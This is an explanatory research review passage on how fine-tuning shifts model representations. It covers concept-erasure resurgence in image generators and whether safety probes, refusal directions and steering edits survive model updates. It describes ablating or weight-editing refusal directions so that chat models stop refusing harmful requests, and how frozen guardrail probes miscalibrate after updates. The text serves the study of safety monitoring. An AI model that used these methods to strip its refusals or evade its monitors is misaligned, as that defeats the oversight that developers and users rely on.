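Khayatan and colleagues wanted to know whether a single vector could turn an old concept into its fine-tuned version. If $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the original and fine-tuned model's activations for picture $m$, and $A_k$ is the set of pictures in the original cluster $k$, the shift vector is

$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}(b_m-a_m)$$

Adding it to the old concept $u_k$ gives the shifted concept:

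$$u_k^{\text{shifted}}=u_k+\alpha\,\Delta_k$$

The strength α is normally 1. Suppose a cluster contains two pictures with activations (1, 1) and (3, 1), so the concept is at their average, (2, 1). If training moves the activations to (1, 4) and (3, 2), the shifts are (0, 3) and (0, 1). The average shift is (0, 2), so with α = 1 the shifted concept is at (2, 3).

The team tested 14 words on each of the three datasets. Most shifted concepts shared more words with their fine-tuned matches than the unshifted ones did, but recovery was only partial. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a different model, Khayatan and colleagues reported nearly complete recovery for many concepts.

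In the example, (2, 3) is also the average of the two new activations. This holds for any K-means cluster when α is 1, because adding the average change to the old average gives the new average. The test therefore measures how well the pictures that used to form a group still match one of the fine-tuned model's groups. It doesn't show that the new concepts were already present in the original model. This use of averages may also be why an α of 1, or close to it, worked best on all three datasets. Applying the shift vectors to the original model takes almost no computation, but computing them requires a fine-tuned model.

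Recovery was better when the pictures in a cluster moved in similar directions. The team measured this consistency as the average cosine between each picture's shift and the shift vector:

$$\text{consistency}_k=\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m\in A_k}\cos(b_m-a_m,\;\Delta_k)$$

Khayatan and colleagues measured recovery as the relative increase in a concept's cosine similarity with its fine-tuned match. Across the concepts for "dog", "person", "bus" and "car", they found that consistency and recovery had a correlation of 0.65 for colours, 0.58 for places and 0.45 for feelings.

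How far a concept moved could explain part of this. A concept whose cosine with its match is already 0.98 can gain at most 2%, while one that starts at 0.6 can gain up to 67%. Small shifts may also be less consistent, because random changes make up more of them. In the earlier version, recovery increased with the length of the shift vector. Comparing only concepts that had moved equally far would separate the two explanations.

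### From prompt to picture

Most image generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. During training, developers mix an image $x_0$ with random noise ε,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

and a denoising network learns to predict ε from the mixture and the caption. The number $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 for an almost clean image and close to 0 for almost pure noise. To make a new picture, a text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and the denoising network starts from pure noise, predicts the noise and removes part of it, many times over. Its cross-attention layers let each part of the picture draw on the token vectors that are relevant to it. The concept "dog" could therefore lie in the text encoder's vector for the word, in the cross-attention weights that turn this vector into visual information, or in the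 rest of the denoising network, which produces the shapes and textures of a dog.

To measure drift in a diffusion model's activations, researchers would have to give both checkpoints the same prompt, noisy image and noise level, because the denoising network takes all three as input.

### When one dog becomes every dog

DreamBooth, a method Google researchers introduced in 2022, fine-tunes an image generator on a few pictures of one subject. The captions pair a rare token with the subject's class, such as "dog". The user can then put the token into a prompt and get that particular dog in a new setting. But training can also change what the model generates for the whole class, so that a prompt for "a dog" produces the dog in the photos. The researchers called this language drift.

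The one-step formula for a linear layer predicts that fine-tuning on one dog will also change how the model draws dogs in general, because the captions for the two are nearly the same. DreamBooth reduces this side effect by adding the original model's pictures of ordinary dogs to the training data. Like self-distillation, this method uses the output of an earlier copy of the model as a reference.

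The evidence for language drift came from generated pictures, not from measurements of the model's activations. If the text encoder is frozen, its vectors for "a dog" can't have changed, so the drift must be in the denoising network. The pictures can't show whether the drift is in the cross-attention weights or deeper in the network.

### Erased concepts that return

Developers also fine-tune image generators to remove concepts, such as a celebrity's face or violent scenes. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the removal survives later training. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and then fine-tuned each resulting model on other concepts of the same kind. For example, after removing 100 celebrities, they trained the model on pictures of different celebrities.

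The table shows how often automatic classifiers detected the erased concept in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after this fine-tuning. The objects were cars, ships and birds. One method damaged the model too badly for it to be tested on unsafe content.

| Erasure method | Celebrities | Objects | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% to 95% | 19% to 99% | 0% to 10% | 55% to 84% |
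| SDD | 56% to 97% | 0% to 36% | 0% to 10% | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0% to 69% | 0% to 99% | 0% to 37% | 32% to 88% |
| SHS | 8% to 89% | 40% to 100% | 0% to 13% | 40% to 85% |
| SalUn | 36% to 94% | 83% to 91% | 0% to 10% | 84% to 87% |
| MACE | 4% to 39% | 5% to 3% | 10% to 27% | 28% to 32% |
| UCE | 0% to 0% | 2% to 3% | 0% to 0% | 65% to 67% |

The team calls this concept resurgence. They measured only pictures, but the celebrity test also gives evidence about the weights. The new training data contained none of the erased celebrities, so the model can't have learned their faces from it. Most of the information needed to draw them must have survived the erasure, as the facts about invented people did in the experiment on spurious forgetting. In a model from which MACE had removed ten celebrities, resurgence took only 20 training steps on a set of 250 pictures.

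The new data, which Suriyakumar and colleagues describe as unrelated, involves unrelated people but a related task. Training on "a portrait of" one celebrity is likely to affect prompts for another because the prompts are so similar. The main experiments don't show whether training on landscapes would also bring back a face.

The erased concept sometimes appeared when the prompt asked for something else. One model had lost the ability to draw cars, but after fine-tuning it drew a car when prompted for an airplane. This problem occurred in at least one test for four of the seven methods, including UCE, which looked the most stable in the table. Tests that use only prompts naming the erased concept can therefore miss its return.

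### Why some erasures last longer

UCE changes only the cross-attention weights that read the token vectors. It calculates new weights, without training the model, that make a celebrity's name act like a more general phrase such as "a person". The team found no resurgence of the erased concept when they fine-tuned the model with LoRA, and a little when they fine-tuned the full model or only the cross-attention layers. They suggest that the edit is robust both because it is direct and because of where it is made.

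UCE's small later rise in unsafe content doesn't mean that the erasure lasted, because two-thirds of its test pictures were still unsafe after erasure. SalUn has the same problem with objects and unsafe content, where its scores also started high. With ESD, resurgence grew as the team erased more celebrities or objects at once, but the other six methods didn't show this pattern.

Even a stable edit may leave most of the visual information in place. According to *VisualErase* (2026), most erasure methods change how the text guides the picture, and an attack that uses no text can still recover erased concepts. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) cites tests in which erased models had to complete a partial or partly denoised picture, and many still showed traces of the concept. A model that no longer links a name to a face can therefore still produce the face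 from other inputs. Similarly, a chat model can be fair when a prompt names a race but biased when it only hints at one.

*AEGIS* (2026) uses a measure closer to the model's internal computation. It compares the noise the denoising network predicts for a prompt before and after erasure, and finds that successful erasure changes this prediction substantially. But the predicted noise is still an output, so a large change shows only that the model responds differently to the prompt. The concept may still be present in the model's activations.

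Targeted training can bring concepts back even faster. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers erased Van Gogh's style with six methods, then trained each model with LoRA on pictures in that style. After 100 training steps, each using one picture, the style was recognisable in 81.5% to 100% of test pictures for five methods, including UCE. For the sixth, AdvUnlearn, the share had risen only from 8% to 27.5%.

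This is a harder test of erasure than fine-tuning on other celebrities, but it is weaker evidence that the old concept survived. The models saw the style during training, so they may have relearned it instead of recovering it. The right comparison would be a model that had never seen a Van Gogh. If that model needed many more than 100 pictures to learn the style, the erased models must have kept part of it.

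### Does overlap make resurgence inevitable?

Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, using a linear diffusion model that predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. They treat the erased concept as a set of directions $C$ and assume that erasure makes the prediction zero along those directions. They conclude that some resurgence is inevitable if the gradients from the new data overlap with $C$ at all.

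Their bound doesn't establish this, because it depends on the smallest overlap between $C$ and any direction in the new gradients. If the new data adds even one direction perpendicular to $C$, that overlap is zero, and the bound guarantees only that the gradient's size is at least zero, which is always true.

The gradient can also be calculated exactly. If $P_C$ keeps only the part along the erased directions, and the noise is independent of the image, then

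$$P_C\nabla_W\mathcal L=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;P_C$$

The new images don't appear in this formula. Random noise has a component in every direction, so a model that predicts no noise along $C$ is wrong on any dataset, and training will change its weights there even without overlap. But if the new images contain nothing along $C$, the model learns to treat anything there as noise and remove it. In this simple model, the weights can therefore change along the erased directions without the concept coming back. The experiments with celebrities are much stronger evidence that resurgence happens than the theory is for why it happens.

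### What a reward can do to variety

Developers also train image generators on people's preferences, with a learned reward or directly on pairs of pictures. The formula for the best policy under RLHF shows how this could reduce variety or shift demographic bias. Suppose a generator draws a man in 70% of its pictures of doctors, and the reward model scores those pictures 0.2 higher on average for some irrelevant reason, such as their lighting. If all pictures of men get one score and all pictures of women the other, then with β = 0.1 the best policy draws a man in

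$$\frac{0.7\,e^{2}}{0.7\,e^{2}+0.3}\approx 95\%$$

of its pictures. A small preference in the reward can thus become a large imbalance in the output, even though the reward model never scores gender directly. The same calculation applies to any other feature of the pictures, such as style, age or background.

The objective favours this in theory, but a real training run may stop well before reaching it. Counting the people in pictures before and after training could show whether the balance had shifted, but not whether the representation of doctors or of gender had changed, because the generator could produce the more unequal pictures by using the same concepts in different proportions.

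### Drift in a curved space

Moving every point by the same amount was harmless on the flat sheet of paper used earlier to picture activation space, but it isn't harmless in every geometry. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that place pictures and text in hyperbolic space, where the room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. That suits concepts arranged like a family tree, with general concepts such as "animal" near the centre and specific ones such as "dog" further out.

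Each concept has a cone pointing away from the centre, and the more specific concepts that belong to it should fall inside. If $z$ is the concept's position without the extra coordinate that hyperbolic geometry adds, and $K$ sets how curved the space is, the cone's angle is

$$\arcsin\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt K\,\lVert z\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose that $K=1$ and that "animal" lies at a distance of 0.5 from the centre, with "dog" at 1.5 in the same direction. If training slides the whole space outwards by 1 along that line, the two are still 1 apart. But the cone for "animal" shrinks from about 23 degrees to about 5, so concepts that used to fall inside it may now lie outside. A measure based only on the distances between concepts would not detect this change.

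Liu and colleagues therefore require three things to stay the same when a model learns a new task: the distances between items of the same type, the distances between pictures and their texts, and each item's distance from the centre. They prove that, if the old items spread across enough dimensions, all three stay the same only when pictures and texts rotate together around the centre (mirroring them together would also work). If only the pictures rotated, the distances between them would stay the same, but they would no longer match their captions.

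The training method they derive is stricter than the theorem. It changes the ordinary weight update δ to

$$\Delta W=\delta\,(I-P)$$

where $P$ keeps the part of an input that lies in the directions used by old inputs, and $I$ leaves an input unchanged. For any old input $x$, $(I-P)x$ is zero, so the update doesn't move it at all. In terms of the one-step formula, the method removes from each new example whatever it has in common with the old ones. The theorem would allow the old representations to rotate, but this update holds them still and so rules out even harmless drift. Liu and colleagues report less forgetting on several benchmarks. Taken literally, though, the formula leaves no room for learning once the old inputs cover every dimension.

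The theory doesn't cover drift that builds up through a deep network, because the image and text encoders are frozen and training changes only a transformation layer after each of them. These models also match pictures with text instead of generating either. The special geometry limits the results further, because the third condition matters only when distance from the centre is meaningful. An ordinary CLIP model compares pictures and captions by the angle between their vectors, so making a vector longer doesn't change its matches.

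## Do old probes and steering vectors still work after an update?

An update can break a probe, a steering vector or an SAE even when the model still represents the concept, because the tool's values stay fixed while the model's activations change. Whether this happens depends on the concept and the update. In the models tested so far, a base model's truth direction works about as well in the chat version as the chat version's own, but a base model's refusal direction usually doesn't. Fine-tuning a chat model often breaks old probes. Developers can usually repair them with little effort, but they also have to check the cut-off each probe uses to decide whether a concept is present.

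### Truth transfers, refusal mostly doesn't

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base, SFT-only and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They computed a truth direction from the difference of means between true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They describe the cosine similarities between the Llama versions' truth directions as high, but those between the base model's refusal direction and the post-trained versions' refusal directions as very low.

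To see whether an old probe still worked, the team trained probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. On the Llama chat model's activations, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than the chat model's own probe. Across Llama and Mistral, the base probe scored higher in 12 of 18 comparisons.

The team also used the direction to flip answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". If P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

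$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}}}{1-P_{\text{before}}}$$

The steering score is 0 if steering changes nothing and 1 if it flips every answer with certainty. In the later Llama versions, the base direction scored 0.66 to 0.92, always within 0.04 of the score for the model's own direction. The test used simple statements with one-word answers, so the result doesn't show that the direction would make a chat model more honest in a long answer.

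For refusal, the team removed a direction from the chat model's activations to stop it refusing harmful requests, or added one to make it refuse harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Chat model | Harmful, unsteered | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless, unsteered | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
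| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

The base direction had little effect in Llama and Gemma, except that adding it made the Llama SFT version refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du, Li and colleagues count Qwen as a failure too, but removing the base direction from Qwen cut refusals from 85% to 13%.

### Possible reasons for the difference

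Nobody has established why truth directions transfer better than refusal directions. One hypothesis is that pretraining rewards a model for distinguishing true statements from false ones, because this helps it predict text, but does little to teach it to refuse requests. The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its refusal direction lowered this only to 17%. That direction may therefore represent harmful content more than a decision to refuse. This would fit Galichin and colleagues' finding that base-model features can rebuild a chat model's refusal direction, but only if the chat model's activations are used to choose them. In Olmo 3, too, harm directions extracted after SFT steered the chat model much better than those extracted earlier.

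How the directions were measured may also explain part of the difference. Du, Li and colleagues searched all layers and token positions for the most effective refusal direction. In Llama, they selected the fourth-last prompt token for the base model, the second-last for the SFT model and the last for the chat model. Directions from different tokens can differ even within one model. But both Gemma directions came from the last token, and transfer was still poor.

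A third possibility is that the base direction is too short. Adding a short vector moves the activations only slightly, which could explain why adding the base direction failed. It would not explain why removing the direction failed, because removal has the same effect whatever the direction's length. Comparing directions at the same token and rescaling them to the same length would test the last two explanations.

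### Stored facts

Du, Li and colleagues also looked for where the models store facts. They ran a model on a true statement and on a false one with a different subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". Then they reran the false statement, replacing the activation at one layer and token with the corresponding activation from the true statement. If the answer moved towards "TRUE", that layer and token carried relevant information. They repeated this for every layer and token to map where that information was.

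On all seven datasets, the maps for the Llama base model and its later versions had a correlation of at least 0.97. The method sets the lower half of the range of values to zero before comparing the maps, which probably raises the correlation. Individual points still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the team moved activations from the base model into a later version, the later version almost always used them correctly. The reverse often failed. The team concludes that later training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones. Refusal seems to transfer better from the later model to the base model, since Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model.

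### Steering built into the weights

Developers can build a steering direction into a model's weights before they release it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether this kind of steering survives later training. If $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $W$ is a matrix that adds its output to the activations, the edit is

$$W' = W - a\,d\,d^{\mathsf T}W$$

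With $a = 1$, the matrix's output has no component along $d$. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the direction instead. The team weakened or removed refusal in five chat models, and separately strengthened a direction for short answers. They then trained all the weights with SFT on general instructions or with PPO on conversation prompts.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused and the average number of tokens in answers to prompts that asked for a brief summary.

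| Model | Refusals, before and after edit | After SFT | After RLHF | Length, before and after edit | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 to 8 | 63 | 8 | 82 to 53 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 to 1 | 51 | 1 | 170 to 85 | 70 | 77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 to 4 | 45 | 3 | 130 to 76 | 64 | 75 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 to 4 | 62 | 10 | 127 to 72 | 128 | 75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 to 12 | 86 | 14 | 31 to 17 | 27 | 15 |

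On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect after SFT and 2% after RLHF. The brevity edit lost 27% after SFT and none after RLHF. SFT and RLHF used different data, so these results don't show that RLHF preserves edits better. The team estimates that about 0.1% of the SFT answers were refusals, which directly opposed the refusal edit, while the RLHF reward opposed it more weakly. They suggest that steering weakens when training opposes it, but they didn't vary the amount of opposing data. SOLAR's answers also returned to their full length after SFT, even though little in the SFT data opposed short answers.

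Comparing the edited model with the original can also mislead, because SFT itself can change the refusal rate. SFT raised refusals in an unedited SOLAR from 60% to 79%, while the edited model refused 62% after the same training. The edit therefore still lowered refusals by 17 points, though it appears completely lost if the edited model is compared with the original. The paper has no unedited control for answer length after SFT.

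Training restored less than 2% of the strength that the edited matrices had lost along $d$, even in models that had started refusing again. Glass and colleagues conclude that training brought refusal back without undoing the edit. As with DPO in GPT-2, though, nearly unchanged weights explain little about how the behaviour changed. The team didn't trace the changes responsible or test whether the old direction still controlled refusal in the retrained models.

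A steering vector can also seem to work when its main effect is not the intended one. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares how steering meant to reduce social bias affects pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. This difference might not show up in an overall bias score.

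### Can geometry predict which models will steer?

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, proposes predicting steerability from the distances between pairs of inputs. The score is a rank correlation between two lists:

$$S=\rho_s(D_X,\,D_y)$$

$D_X$ contains the cosine distance between every pair of activations, and $D_y$ is 0 for pairs with the same label and 1 for pairs with different labels. With two positive and two negative film reviews, for example, S is high if the four pairs with different labels are further apart than the two pairs with the same label.

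The score correlated with steerability at 0.89 across 69 models on artificial sentences about sentiment. Across 35 models, the correlation was 0.96 on film reviews and 0.97 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. All three results depend on labelled examples and come from sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector and don't generate text.

Raju trained a linear probe on the vectors, moved them along the probe's direction, and measured "steerability" as the largest fall in the probe's accuracy. This is narrower than changing what a chat model writes. In a balanced test with two classes, a large enough move makes the probe put every sentence in the same class, which leaves its accuracy at 50%. The measure therefore depends heavily on the probe's starting accuracy. A probe that starts at 95% can lose 45 points, but one that starts at 60% can lose only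 10.

This may be why the Fisher discriminant, an older measure of class separation, predicted steerability almost as well, with correlations of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.95. Raju's score still correlated with steerability at 0.62 to 0.76 after controlling for the Fisher discriminant and another separation measure. The score may add useful information about embedding models, but steering a chat model also depends on how the later layers respond.

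A version without labels randomly splits the numbers in each vector into two halves and checks whether both halves rank the distances between inputs in the same order. It hardly predicted steerability on film reviews (correlation 0.10).

### Pairwise distances as a drift alarm

Raju's drift test does use generative models, and it needs no labels. It compares the distances before and after an update:

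$$\text{drift}=1-\rho_s(D_{\text{before}},\,D_{\text{after}})$$

This is representational similarity analysis with ranks. Across 23 pairs of models with up to 7 billion parameters, the average drift was 25% by this score and 13% by a CKA-based one. The two scores have different scales, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that this score detects change better. Raju attributes the gap partly to CKA's inability to detect rotations, but rotations don't change cosine distances either. Raju also added a chat template wherever a model had one, so many chat models probably received tokens that their base versions did not, which could have increased the measured drift.

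The pairwise score was only slightly better than CKA as an alarm. Raju added increasing noise to 26 embedding models and set the alarm threshold at 5% for both scores. The pairwise score reached the threshold first in 19 models and tied with CKA in the other seven. In another test, Raju added LoRA changes of various sizes to language models. The pairwise score detected damage with an AUROC of 0.990, compared with 0.987 for CKA and 0.988 for Procrustes. When accuracy had barely fallen, Procrustes raised false alarms in roughly 40% of cases, and the other two in about 7%. These tests measured general damage, but a probe for one concept can fail even when the model has no general damage.

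### Reusing a feature dictionary

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues reported that SAEs trained on base models could usually reconstruct the activations of the chat versions, as Du, Li and colleagues note. Galichin and colleagues later reported consistent results.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that features keep their meaning, because an SAE can rebuild a changed activation from different features. In Chopra's tests, the mismatch between old and new features grew as fine-tuning went on. On a sentence-comparison task, the cosine similarity between old and new features in the deepest layer tested fell from 0.74 after the first 400 training examples to 0.56 after all 2,000. A frozen SAE can exaggerate such changes, so anyone who relies on a particular feature should also check that it still fires on the right examples and that steering with it still has the expected effect.

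### How often do old probes fail?

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then froze the probes and updated the models. Some updates quantized the models, which means storing their weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned them with LoRA, or with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

Quantization lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of 840 tests, and never left a probe with an AUROC below 0.70. LoRA caused a drop of at least 0.05 in 43% of tests, and QLoRA in 54%. Each pushed the AUROC below 0.70 in about 14% of tests. Many of these tests used the same models and layers, so they aren't independent.

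Results also varied widely by concept. Across all the updates, probes for private information showed a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Duan started from models that already refused requests, and the refusal probe distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resembled them, so it didn't have to detect the decision to refuse. Its stability therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the poor transfer of refusal directions from base models.

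### Good ranking, wrong cut-off

A probe can still rank inputs correctly after an update but raise far too many false alarms. Suppose the scores of harmless requests have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a cut-off of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the same cut-off flags about 15%. AUROC doesn't change, because harmful requests also score 1.3 higher.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this problem in released models. They chose cut-offs that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then ran 18 tests across 16 public updates. In 11 tests, the share flagged at least doubled or at least halved. In the worst case, it rose from 1% to 15%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so checking AUROC alone would have missed every failure.

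### Comparing the repairs

Refitting the probe is the most direct repair. In a sample of Duan's tests, a refitted probe typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the concept was usually still readable. Refitting can work even after training that deliberately targets a probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), refitted probes separated harmful from harmless inputs about as well as before, though some later layers became harder to read when the detector was retrained during training. The main drawback is that refitting requires labelled examples, and a refitted probe can still learn a shortcut such as prompt length.

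Realignment doesn't need labels. The developer runs the same prompts through both models and finds the rotation $R$ that best turns the new activations $h'_i$ back into the old ones, $h_i$:

$$\min_R \sum_i \lVert R\,h'_i-h_i\rVert^2,\qquad R^{\mathsf T}R=I$$

The old probe then takes $Rh'$ as input. This would repair the probe that failed after the quarter turn of the cat and dog clouds. But a rotation can't restore a gap between two groups that have moved closer together. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions also has about 8.4 million free parameters, and a few hundred prompts determine it only along the directions in which those prompts vary.

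Duan used a similar label-free map, and it met the repair criterion in all 111 tests that needed a repair. The criterion required recovering only half of the lost AUROC, but the actual results were much better. For harmfulness, AUROC returned to about 0.95, its level before the updates. Other evidence is more mixed. Shire and Kim cite a test that carried probes through the training stages of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B. Most of the loss in probe performance came at SFT. Realignment recovered much of it, but sometimes left the probe worse than it was without realignment.

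Realignment doesn't reliably fix the cut-off either. In Shire and Kim's tests, it preserved AUROC. But even with a rotation, the share of harmless prompts flagged was often more than 1.5 times the target or less than two-thirds of it. Scoring stored harmless prompts on the new model and choosing a new cut-off brought the share back to about 1% in all nine tests of their first phase. The stored prompts have to resemble those real users send.

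A fixed set of prompts can also be used to check whether a repair is needed. Shire and Kim estimated the share of false alarms from the mean and spread of the harmless prompts' scores. Their method flagged 92% of the cases in which the share had doubled or halved, and only 10% of the others. A general test for any change in the scores flagged 46% of the others, so relying on such a test may lead to many unnecessary repairs.

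The fixed set also needs some labelled harmful prompts, because harmless prompts can't reveal every failure. Suppose harmful requests in the earlier example score 4 on average, with the same standard deviation, so the probe catches 95% of them. If an update lowers their average to 3 but doesn't change the harmless scores, the probe catches only 75% of harmful requests, while the false alarm rate stays at 1%.

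| Method | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the probe | Labelled examples | It learns a shortcut, or labels are scarce |
| Realign the activations | The same unlabelled prompts on both models | The groups have moved together, or the cut-off stays wrong |
| Choose a new cut-off | Harmless prompts like those in real use | The probe has become worse at ranking |
| Monitor a fixed set | Stored prompts and their old scores | The set misses the inputs that changed, and nothing is repaired |

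The same rotation could in principle carry a steering vector $d$ into the new space, as $R^{\mathsf T}d$, but Duan's repair and Shire and Kim's were both only for probes. Glass and colleagues recommend computing a new steering vector after fine-tuning where possible. They also recommend testing the model's behaviour again, because an edit can remain in the weights after its effect has gone.
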